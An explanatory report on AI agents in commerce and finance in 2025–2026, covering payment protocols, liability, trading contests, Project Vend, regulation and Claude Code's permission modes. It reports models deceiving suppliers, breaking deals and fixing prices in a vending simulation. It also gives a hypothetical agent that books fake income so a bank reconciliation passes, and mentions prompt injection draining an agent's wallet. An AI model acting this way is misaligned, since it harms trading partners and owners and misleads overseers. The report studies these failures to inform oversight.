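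A buyer cannot reverse a settled transfer, but the seller can send the money back. An escrow also allows cancellation, because it holds the money until the purchase is complete. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) examined an escrow on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. In August 2026 the escrow authorised 168,506 payments, cancelled 109 before completion and refunded 70. Bitquery infers that buyers were satisfied, but some may not have known how to complain.

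| Design | Launch | State in late 2026 | Who can use it | Can a buyer reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | Live | Customers of participating banks | By refund or card dispute |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | April 2025 | Live pilots and tests | Participating banks and businesses | By refund or card dispute |
| AP2 | September 2025 | Open standard, volume unknown | Any developer | Depends on the payment method |
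| ACP | September 2025 | Open standard, no longer the main route in ChatGPT | Merchants and developers | By refund or card dispute |
| x402 | May 2025 | Live, with nearly 200 million payments | Anyone with a suitable wallet | Only with the seller's help or an escrow |

The designs can also be combined. Mastercard has built a newer service on x402, and its product chief, Jorn Lambert, says x402's messages can arrange both card and stablecoin payments.

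### Nine payments under one budget

Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June with more than 30 partners. The service is for frequent small purchases, some worth only a fraction of a cent.

In October Mastercard published a demonstration, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026), in which an agent makes nine payments to two merchants under one approved budget. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes what appears to be the same demonstration, in which a woman who makes snack bars gives her agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The money has to cover images, music, a script and advertising.

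Mastercard explains the sequence with a similar example, a coffee shop that wants a website. The agent finds providers and presents a plan with an estimated cost. The shop approves the plan by setting a spending limit, which a program on a blockchain records. The agent then pays with vouchers, signed credentials that a provider can check without waiting for the blockchain. Each provider later submits its vouchers together for settlement, which Mastercard guarantees.

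The split between the merchants could look like this, with invented amounts:

- seven payments of 12 dollars to a supplier of images and music, for a total of 84 dollars
- two payments of 150 dollars to an advertising service, for a total of 300 dollars

The agent has spent 384 dollars and has 16 left. It can buy one more image for 12 dollars, but not another advertisement. The owner approved one budget rather than each of the nine payments, and the sellers can submit their claims in two bundles. Bundling matters for very small payments. Bitquery found that network fees took about a fifth of a typical agent payment on Base, where the largest facilitator posted every payment separately.

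The budget limits the loss to 400 dollars but does not protect the owner from a poor campaign. If all seven images are unusable, she has still spent 84 dollars on them. Mastercard's guarantee does not address this, since it ensures that sellers get paid. The agent also writes the plan, so an owner who approves it without much thought lets the agent choose the sellers and purchases. Analysts in Anthropic's trial usually took the option their agent favoured, which suggests that such approvals will be common.

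### Invoices that a person has already approved

Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust, announced on 20 October 2026, gives the agent much less to decide. BILL helps businesses pay their bills, and Billtrust helps suppliers collect payment. Many suppliers want customers to pay on their own websites, so an employee often has to log in and enter card details even after a manager has approved the invoice.

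In the pilot, the buyer approves the invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent then takes a payment token to the supplier's website, and Billtrust recognises the agent from its registration with Visa. The token replaces the login details that companies would otherwise have to share, as FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026) explains. The agent cannot choose which invoices to pay, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026).

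A person still approves each invoice in this pilot, so the snack-bar maker would have to approve nine times if her nine purchases were nine invoices. Business Standard reports that the payments need no "human authentication", but this is true only on the supplier's website.

The pilot's payments are also easier to check afterwards than the advertising campaign's purchases. Each payment should match an approved invoice, so software can find a duplicate or a wrong amount. The campaign has no list of approved invoices, so someone has to judge whether each purchase was useful.

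*BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BILL's pilot, in which an agent pays approved invoices through supplier portals, is the first live one of its kind. The pilot handles real transactions, but the companies have not disclosed how many, how much money they involve, or when other businesses can join. Demand is also uncertain. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that small businesses are more interested in AI that tracks bills than in AI that pays bills.

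### How much money agents move

The best public data cover x402 payments, because these are recorded on blockchains that anyone can read. The Cryptonomist's *Autonomous AI agent payments hit $73M+ as 176M on-chain buys surge* (2026) attributes 176 million payments, worth $73 million in total, to agents between May 2025 and April 2026. It gives the average payment as 31 cents, but its totals imply 41 cents. More seriously, a blockchain does not record whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person's app made a payment.

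Hodge tried to separate them. He started with payments made through known facilitators on three blockchains from May 2025 until his article appeared in September 2026. He then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He applied two tests to estimate how much of the rest came from agents.

The loose test counts payers whose average payment was below a dollar and whose amounts varied, on the theory that an agent makes different purchases while a script repeats the same one. The strict test also requires activity over several months and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents.

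| Payments included | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| Payments left after the three exclusions | $25.6 million |
| Possible agents, loose test (7.5%) | about $1.9 million |
| Likely agents, strict test (0.6%) | about $150,000 |

Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price. They may also count ordinary programs as agents if the programs' purchases vary. But even if every dollar left after the exclusions came from agents, the total would be small for the world's most widely used agent payment system.

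Bitquery reports a far larger sum, 2.59 billion dollars in August 2026 alone. It counts every payment with the type of signature that x402 uses, including many unrelated to x402. About nine tenths of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Excluding that contract leaves 317 million dollars, most of which is not agents' spending either.

Bitquery estimates that agents moved about 57,000 dollars on Base and Polygon that month. This is probably too low, because the same article also gives that amount for Polygon alone. One wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents in 52 days, which adds roughly 55,000 dollars for August. The corrected total is still tiny, and most of it comes from two repetitive flows: that wallet paying a single address, and a few hundred addresses on Polygon sending one cent at a time to a few dozen others. These look more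 like tests or automatic traffic than shopping, although Bitquery cannot establish their purpose.

Few sellers earn much from these payments. In August, the median seller on Base took in $2.50, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment. But 97% of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading in August. A small group of services therefore seems to have regular customers, which could be agents or scripts.

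Card networks have published no comparable counts. Larger figures for AI shopping usually don't measure payments made by agents. Salesforce linked AI and agents to 262 billion dollars of online holiday sales in 2025, as the State of AI Report notes, but that total covers any sale AI influenced. A shopper who asks a chatbot about headphones and then buys them on a website can count. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) says this kind of shopping is already mainstream but objects to calling it agentic commerce, since the person still makes the purchase.

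### The claim that personal agents are a turning point

In October 2026 Lambert told Roberts that the market was at "a bit of a turning point". He attributed this to mass-market personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A year earlier, he and others in the industry had expected growth to depend on MCP and ACP, which take some technical skill to use. With a personal agent, the user only has to ask for something.

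This is a plausible reason for growth, but Lambert gave no figures. He also described adoption mainly as still to come, and Mastercard benefits if merchants prepare for it. A popular agent does not necessarily make many purchases, since someone may use Muse every day to compare prices and still pay on the shop's website.

Other evidence from that autumn suggests that many people do this. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects people to gain confidence gradually through use.

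Hodge found that the number of agents paying through x402 rose until mid-2026 and then fell, and that they spent only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His data end before the October claim and exclude cards, so they cannot refute it. Card networks could settle the question by publishing how many purchases agents complete without a final click and how many customers let an agent buy again.

### Who bears the loss

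The law mostly classifies payments by whether the payer authorised them. This works well for theft but less well when an agent has permission to buy but chooses badly.

In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' debit cards and electronic bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone without actual authority makes it and the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days loses at most 50 dollars, and one who reports it later can lose 500 dollars or more. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

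A bank could argue that a consumer who gives an agent a payment credential is in the same position. The rule refers to a "person", and an agent is software, so the comparison is uncertain. The bank could also argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the payment. Either argument would leave the consumer with the loss if the agent bought the wrong lamp. A payment made by a thief who stole the agent's token is much more clearly unauthorised.

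Credit cards give somewhat more protection. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, and cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. Mastercard and Visa have similar dispute rules. None of these rules clearly helps a buyer whose agent ordered a blue lamp instead of a green one if the merchant delivered the blue lamp as described. The mandate then becomes important evidence. A mandate for a green lamp lets the buyer argue that the agent had no authority to buy a blue one, while a mandate for just "a desk lamp under 50 dollars" helps the merchant.

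In the European Union, payers must normally confirm online payments through strong customer authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and links the approval to a specific amount and payee. A cart mandate fits this rule well because the amount and payee are known when the user signs, but an intent mandate for "boxes from either supplier, up to 120 dollars" does not fit well because it leaves both undecided.

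Banks can skip strong authentication for some small payments, but the payer has to authenticate again after a certain number of payments or a certain total amount. The rules also allow payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription with a varying price. An agent acts for the buyer, so its purchases do not fit this category neatly. The consumer normally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong authentication.

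European consumers also have a remedy that does not depend on the payment. They can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, even if their agent chose badly. Custom-made goods are among the exceptions, and the buyer may have to pay for return postage. The United States has no general right like this for online purchases. Businesses have weaker protection in both places, and the shop that bought unsuitable boxes would depend mainly on its contracts with the supplier and the bank.

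| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's card token | The bank or merchant, apart from a limited amount |
| The merchant sends the wrong goods | The merchant, after a refund or dispute |
| The agent makes a poor choice within its mandate | The buyer, unless the goods can go back |
| The agent exceeds its mandate | Unclear, and dependent on the record and the contracts |
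| The agent sends stablecoins to a dishonest seller | The buyer, unless an escrow still holds the money |

The rules are least settled for stablecoin payments. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some of these payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

Regulators began to address agents more directly in 2026. In January, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the Mills Review of how AI, including autonomous agents, could change consumer finance. In March, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that consumer law holds them responsible for what their AI agents do, as it does for their employees. That advice would cover the online shop's refund agent, but it does not settle what happens when a shopper's own agent makes a mistake.

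The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also covers the reported 73 million dollars of agent payments in its AI incident monitor. *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) classifies the payments as a hazard rather than an incident because they had not yet caused harm. It cites gaps in regulation and the disruption that would follow if the dominant stablecoin failed.

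### Should agents hold their own money?

Roberts (2026) describes agentic commerce as agents "carrying purses of digital money" to spend for their users. Several companies now sell products for this. Coinbase offers a tool that connects Claude and the code editor Cursor to its blockchain (Fortune, 2026), and the payment company MoonPay has announced a wallet for consumers' agents (Roberts, 2026, *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*).

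Very small purchases are the best argument for this. An agent that needs one exchange rate can pay a cent for it without opening an account, and Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* notes that x402 also avoids the wait for human approval. Merchants have traditionally found payments of a few cents impractical, partly because processing them costs too much. A separate wallet also limits losses. If the shop puts 20 dollars in it and keeps other credentials out of the agent's reach, the agent can lose at most 20 dollars.

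PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents need permission to spend money rather than money of their own. A company that puts 50 dollars in each of 1,000 agents' wallets ties up 50,000 dollars, even if most agents spend nothing that week. With permissions, the money stays in one account, and the company can set limits by payee and purpose or cancel an agent's authority immediately.

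Giving an agent permissions is also safer than giving it the key to a wallet. A prompt injection can make an agent with the key transfer the wallet's contents, and nobody can reverse the transfer. Hodge adds that existing controls may fail to detect a problem, because each payment is too small to trigger a check and there are far more payments than the controls were designed for.

The two arrangements differ less when a program on the blockchain limits how much the wallet can spend and whom it can pay, much as a bank can with a card token. With those limits, a small prepaid balance is reasonable for data that costs a cent, since disputing the purchase would cost more than that. For a 400-dollar campaign or a supplier's invoice, a limited permission to use a card is safer because the buyer may still be able to get the money back.

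## 2025 and 2026: agents that trade, keep books and run small businesses

A purchasing agent finds a seller for something its owner has decided to buy. A trading agent must also decide what to buy, and a shopkeeping agent must choose its stock and prices. A bad choice rarely produces an error message. It appears later as a loss, which can also come from bad luck.

### Trading algorithms and trading agents

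Computers traded automatically long before language models existed. The simplest trading algorithms follow rules that people wrote, such as "buy 100 shares when the average price of the last 10 days rises above the average of the last 50". Others use a model trained to estimate one quantity, such as the price a minute from now, and a rule that turns the estimate into an order.

A language-model agent chooses the trade itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as systems that, unlike traditional automation, plan, decide and act without predefined rules, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade execution agents, which analyse the market, devise a strategy and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

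| Decision | Fixed rules | Narrow model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | People, in advance | People, in advance | The agent, within the reach of its tools |
| When to buy or sell | The rule | The model's estimate and a rule | The agent |
| How much to risk | People, in advance | People, in advance | The agent, up to any cap in the software |
| When to change strategy | People | People, who retrain the model | The agent, at any step |

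An older trading algorithm can be highly autonomous, because nobody approves its individual orders. But if it follows a fixed rule, a firm can run it on years of past prices and see exactly what it would have done. This test is less informative for a language model, which may have learned from its training text how those markets turned out.

### Alpha Arena

*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the research company Nof1, gives this problem of memorised answers as a reason to test models in live markets. In October 2025 Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena to find out whether a language model could trade with minimal guidance and no special training. Six models each received 10,000 dollars of real money, whereas some of the trading calls in Anthropic's usage records may have been practice.

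The models traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. They used perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of a coin and let a trader take a position much larger than the deposit. All six worked from the same prompts for just over a fortnight, as Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports. The contest ended on 3 November, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

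| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MAX | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the six accounts fell from $60,000 to $42,298, a loss of about 30%. Four of the six models lost money.

Cash is easy to beat in a rising market, so a fairer comparison is with holding the same coins over the same days. If the coins had risen 30%, Qwen's 22% gain would have been worse than holding them. An agent that lost 2% would still have done better than holding if the coins had fallen 10%. Leverage also complicates the comparison, because an agent whose position is three times its deposit gains 30% when the price rises 10%, even though it has judged the market no better than someone who held the coins.

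Fees can also decide such a contest, because an exchange charges them on the position rather than the deposit. Suppose the fee is 0.05% per order and an agent uses its $10,000 to hold a $100,000 position. Opening the position costs $50, and so does closing it. After ten such trades, the agent has paid $1,000 in fees, a tenth of its account, even if the price has not moved.

### Skill and luck over sixteen days

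A few weeks of returns can't show whether the winner traded well. Suppose a trader has no skill, so its average return is zero, and its account typically moves 5% up or down in a day. This typical movement is the standard deviation, σ. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over *n* days is

σ√n = 5% × √16 = 20%.

A gain of 22% is then 1.1 standard deviations above average. With normally distributed returns, one unskilled trader does at least that well 13.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of six does is

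1 − (1 − 0.136)⁶ ≈ 0.58.

More than half of such contests would therefore produce a winner like Qwen even if no entrant had any trading skill. This is a rough estimate, because the 5% is an assumption and models trading the same coins are not fully independent.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the losses. If the accounts moved by the same 5% a day, a loss of 59% would be almost three standard deviations below zero, which is rare. Either the accounts moved by more than that, in which case Qwen's gain is even less impressive, or some models traded in a way that reliably loses money, for example by paying too much in fees.

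A longer trial would help, but it would have to be much longer. If a skilled trader earns an average of μ a day, the average gain reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about

n = (2σ/μ)²

days. For an average gain of 0.5% a day, which would multiply an account about sixfold in a year, this takes 400 days. For a gain of 0.1% a day, still excellent by any professional standard, it takes 10,000 days, or 27 years.

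The standings also changed a lot during the contest. At one point DeepSeek led with a 46% gain and GPT-5 was down 75%, according to Datawallet. DeepSeek had lost nearly all its gain by the end. Nof1's researchers warned that short-term returns may reflect randomness, as *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports. They planned a second season with longer tests and several prompts per model.

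### Currency trading in 2026

A newer trial used foreign exchange instead of cryptocurrency. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested ten agents in live currency markets from April 2026, with 100,000 dollars each. The best agent, which used Alibaba's Qwen, gained 9.9%, and the worst, which used DeepSeek, lost 15.1%.

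According to HKU, models that traded more often or took more risk were not necessarily more profitable. The models' ranking in trading also differed from their ranking in the laboratory's earlier reasoning tests, so a company could not have used those tests to pick the best trader.

Qwen finished first in both contests, but this is at most weak evidence of skill, because it would have had a one-in-ten chance of winning the second even if all ten agents had been equally good. DeepSeek, the only other model to make a profit in Alpha Arena, fell from second place to last. The Alpha Arena standings would have given an investor little basis for choosing between the two.

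### Questions for a financial analyst

Most work in finance doesn't involve trading. Vals AI, a company that tests models, covers the core tasks of a financial analyst in its Finance Agent benchmark. The questions have checkable answers, so luck matters much less than in a trading contest.

| Version and date | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| First results | OpenAI's o3 | 48.3% |
| Version 1.1, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
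| Version 2, June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% |
| Version 2, August 2026 | not named here | 60.60% |

The first result comes from The Decoder, which also reports that o3's answers cost an average of $3.69 each. The May figure comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* and the June figure from its *Finance Agent v2*. The August score comes from *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide by AllMind, which sells financial research software. Scores after May are lower because the test changed, so they don't show that models got worse.

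Version 2 gives partial credit. An agent that gets three of four figures right can earn most of the marks, but an analyst who copies all four into a report still publishes an error. In June, Vals AI counted only perfect answers, and every model scored below 46%. Models handled simple retrieval well but had trouble with multi-step work that depends on precise numbers and industry conventions.

AI also scored below professional analysts on longer work. On Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades whole research reports on a four-point quality scale, analysts scored 2.84 and AI 2.31, according to AllMind's guide. BigFinanceBench, also in the guide, grades the derivation separately from the final answer. This is useful to firms because a faulty method that gives a correct number once will probably give a wrong one the next time.

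These scores all predate the strongest models of late 2026. They also measure only reading and reasoning, so a wrong answer moves no money unless someone acts on it.

### One bookkeeping error over three months

In bookkeeping, each month starts from the previous month's closing balance, so an agent's mistake carries into later months, whereas a question-and-answer test scores each answer separately.

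Suppose the online shop has $10,000 in the bank on 1 January. Every month it receives $8,000 and pays out $7,000. In January the agent finds the same $900 supplier payment in an email and on the bank statement, and records it twice. Everything it records in February and March is correct.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance in the books | $10,000 | $10,100 | $11,100 |
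| Receipts recorded | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Payments recorded | $7,900 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Closing balance in the books | $10,100 | $11,100 | $12,100 |
| Actual balance at the bank | $11,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 |

If the agent made 300 entries over the three months, 299 were right, but all three closing balances are wrong by 900 dollars. If it follows January's pattern and records the payment twice every month, the error grows to 1,800 dollars in February and 2,700 in March.

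Comparing the books with the bank statement reveals the gap but not its cause. A careful bookkeeper looks for the duplicate and deletes it. An agent whose goal is to make the two figures match can instead enter 900 dollars of "other income" in February. The cash balance is then correct and the check passes, but the books show a profit of 100 dollars for January instead of 1,000, and 1,900 for February. If the shop's tax year ends in January, the wrong profit goes into its tax return.

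Matching the balances is therefore weak evidence that an agent keeps good books. A better test would compare its individual entries with an accountant's. The shop can correct a duplicate entry itself when it finds one, but it must rely on the supplier to return a duplicate payment.

### Project Vend

Running a shop combines all of these decisions. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The store was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Its tools included web search, notes and a way to talk to customers on the messaging service Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. People from Andon Labs did the physical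 work.

The store lost money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that Claudius mispriced goods, invented a payment account, and ordered tungsten cubes that it sold at a loss. On 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. Employees could also talk it into discounts, and ordinary customers have the same incentive to try.

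The second phase went better. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and it gained customer-tracking software and a view of its inventory. Other agents joined it, including a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*. Anthropic reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that weeks with a loss became rare. The business remained small, with revenue at one point of 2,649 dollars towards a quarterly target of 15,000, according to AllMind.

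The models, tools and helper agents all changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model. Software that displays what each item cost would help any shopkeeper stop selling at a loss. Legal problems and manipulation by customers continued, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

Andon Labs has since given agents more to run. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. The agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a starting budget of 100,000 dollars. Another agent, Mona, brought in sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and accepted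 a loss on one event for publicity, according to Distill Intelligence. The sales figure does not account for costs, so it does not show whether Mona's business can pay for itself.

### Vending-Bench: profit by breaking promises

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench because a simulation can give researchers many years of results in a few days, while a real shop gives them one result per month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the second version runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the score is the average of five runs. The agent has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and cope with problems such as late deliveries.

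In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same busy street in a simulation. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 broke agreements far more often. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

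Opus 5 also won, with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs had earlier estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year in the version with one machine. The two figures are not directly comparable, because competitors take customers from each other.

The kind of failure changed in about a year and a half. Claudius lost money because customers could persuade it to give things away. Opus 5 made money partly by deceiving others, and a business that used it would risk breaking the law, since price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in most countries. Earning the highest profit in this test therefore does not show that an agent is safe for a shop to use. The result comes from a simulation with no real victims and no regulator, so it is weaker evidence of what the same model would do in a real shop. However, Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable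 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, and made less money than expected.

### Preparing a transaction and executing it

Banks and brokers mostly let agents prepare transactions but not execute them. In the online shop, for example, an agent could read the month's bills, match them with orders and build a file of 40 bank transfers. No money moves until somebody with authority at the bank releases the file. If a clerk notices an error before then, she only loses some time correcting it, whereas an error in a transfer that the agent has already released costs the shop money.

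The best figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm can appear in several rows of this table:

| Agents in use | Share | Number of firms |
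|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | about 48 |
| Act, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | about 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little live supervision | 2% | about 2 |

No more than 9% of the surveyed firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Coding and office work were the most common uses. The firms reported their own use, and the regulators present the results as evidence about those firms rather than the whole industry.

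JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest trading firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Agents could still do research or suggest trades under such a ban. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, announced that the broker would have agents talk to clients from June 2026, with "strict guardrails" and handoffs to people, Claw Times reports.

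Another survey seems to show less caution. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms surveyed, gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. But autonomy can range from sorting invoices by a fixed rule to trading shares. If the survey counted everything below the first row of the British table as autonomy, firms in the two surveys may be using agents in much the same way.

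Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved past the pilot stage. The law firm thinks those 21% are mainly financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in. These constraints let a company give agents more autonomy on a narrow, repeatable task.

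### What supervisors ask for

On 7 December 2026 FINRA published its 2027 oversight report. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access that excludes systems for trading, payments or account changes. It also suggests keeping detailed activity logs and making clear who can shut an agent down.

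This goes further than the previous year's advice. FINRA's *GenAI* listed questions for firms to consider, such as where to put a person in the loop and how to track an agent's actions. The new suggestion restricts what an agent can do, so it works even when nobody is monitoring it. Firms that follow it fully could not use the trade execution agents that FINRA had described.

The logs help people reconstruct what an agent did after something goes wrong, which can be hard when the chain of steps is long, as Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* explains. A broker may have to show why a customer's account bought a particular fund. A log of tool calls can prove what the agent read and ordered, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent placed the order, because the agent's own explanation may not describe what led to it.

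Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that existing rules were not made for autonomous agents and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In the same speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she told central banks to prepare for further surprises from the technology.

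Breeden and FINRA can both be right, because an agent that makes thousands of small decisions an hour leaves no time for approval, but a firm that keeps it away from customers' money doesn't need to approve each one. A firm that wants such an agent to trade needs another safeguard, such as caps enforced by software. The FCA published its own expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

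Some banks have restricted automated access to customer accounts by outside agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank that lets customers use their own agents has to establish which agent made a request, for whom and with what authority. As with purchases, it is unsettled who pays if the agent makes a harmful transaction.

### When many agents act alike

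A cap on each agent does not protect a market if thousands of agents sell at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 investors each have an agent, and each agent has a 10% chance of selling after a piece of bad news. On average, 100 of them sell. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so the number almost always lies between 70 and 130, and the market can absorb it. If all 1,000 use one model that reads the news in the same way, the average is still 100, but now there is a 90% chance that nobody sells and a 10% chance that everybody does.

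Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, since their owners give them different instructions. But a little similarity goes a long way. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, the standard deviation for *N* agents is larger than the independent figure by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 7, and the standard deviation rises from 9.5 to 68.

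This can do damage even if every agent works correctly. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of an agent that moves a customer's idle cash to an account with better interest. If agents control a tenth of a bank's 10 billion pounds of deposits and all find the same better rate, the bank loses a billion pounds of deposits in a day. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments in this way.

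So far this has been shown only in models. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In April it said that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that posed a risk to the system, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Bank of England is therefore running simulations. It planned to test for "herding" that could worsen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In Project Logos, a joint project with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents work as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

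A second worry is that agents might learn to keep prices away from their fair level. 凤凰网 reports that in a simulation by Wharton School researchers, AI programs that traded with each other gradually came to manipulate prices without communicating. Unlike those programs, the vending agents coordinated prices by email, and they kept breaking their agreements.

Regulators have observed that firms rely on the same suppliers, which is one condition for correlated behaviour. In the British survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships, and outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between institutions. These figures are better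 evidence that one faulty update could disrupt many firms at once than that their agents would make the same trades, because two banks can rent computers from the same company and run different models on them.

In the Alpha Arena contest, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did, though all had the same prompts, Protos reports. This is a small piece of evidence that models from different developers can disagree about the same market. The contest had only one account per model, so it could not show how closely a thousand copies of one model would agree.

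## March to December 2026: longer unattended work and approval by software

An agent that asks before each command can work only while someone is there to answer. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It was a research preview, available at first only on the Team plan. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On other plans, newer versions also start in auto mode in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

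### Six permission modes

By December 2026, Claude Code had the following modes, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads the project's files and takes a few other actions | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
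| Plan | Reads and explores, but changes nothing until the user approves a plan | Studying a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the second model's checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reads files and uses tools the user approved beforehand | Scripts and automatic tests |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks | Isolated machines only |

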